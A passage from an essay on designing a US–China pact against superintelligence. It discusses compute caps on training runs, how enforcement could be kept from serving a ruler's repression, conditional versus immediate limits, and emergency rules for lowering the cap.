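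Caplan might still object to the council that would run the pact, even though two rivals that can each veto a decision are far from a world government and each would remain an example to the other's citizens. Scher and colleagues would let members impose sanctions on any country that tried to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, attack its facilities, so to that country two great powers acting together might look much like a world government.

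### Writing limits that do not depend on fear

A pact's wording can reduce the problems a ruler's motives cause. The draft on the book's website defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Governments could argue for years about whether a given system could do this, so the draft bans training above a fixed amount of computation. A ruler can interpret "threat to national security" to include a chatbot that criticises him, but he would find it much harder to reinterpret a limit on the number of arithmetic operations. Governments can sign a pact that defines the hazard this precisely without agreeing on whose survival it protects.

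Both drafts apply the cap to governments as well as companies, so a ruler could not exempt his army, his spies or his own office. But the cap limits the training of new models, and he could still use existing ones to find and arrest his opponents. China would almost certainly refuse a general ban on such use, and the United States might too. They would be more likely to accept a narrower clause, such as one that let governments use chip registers and interviews with researchers only to enforce the pact. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the secret police obeyed this clause, but a government that broke it could not claim that the pact authorized its actions.

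The pact also needs a rule for when its limits begin. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post proposes a "conditional" treaty, which would restrict development only when AI models came too close to being able to threaten the world. An international network of AI safety institutes, including Chinese ones, would judge when models had reached that point. This might appeal to rulers because they would give up little now. But institutes that depend on a government for money or access may hesitate to give it an unwelcome warning.

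Scher and colleagues reject waiting because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would also have to control its use, which would require more intrusive monitoring. A cap that applies from the start avoids this and does not depend on whether Trump or Xi feels threatened at the time.

Governments would have to lower the cap on training runs as better methods made smaller runs more dangerous. Under MIRI's agreement, the head of the technical body could do this at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the American and Chinese governments approved it. A single ruler who no longer feared for their power could therefore undo it by refusing to vote. Negotiators could reverse the rule, so that an emergency limit stayed in force until both governments agreed to lift it. Rulers would be more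 reluctant to sign such a clause, but they would decide while they still feared for their power.
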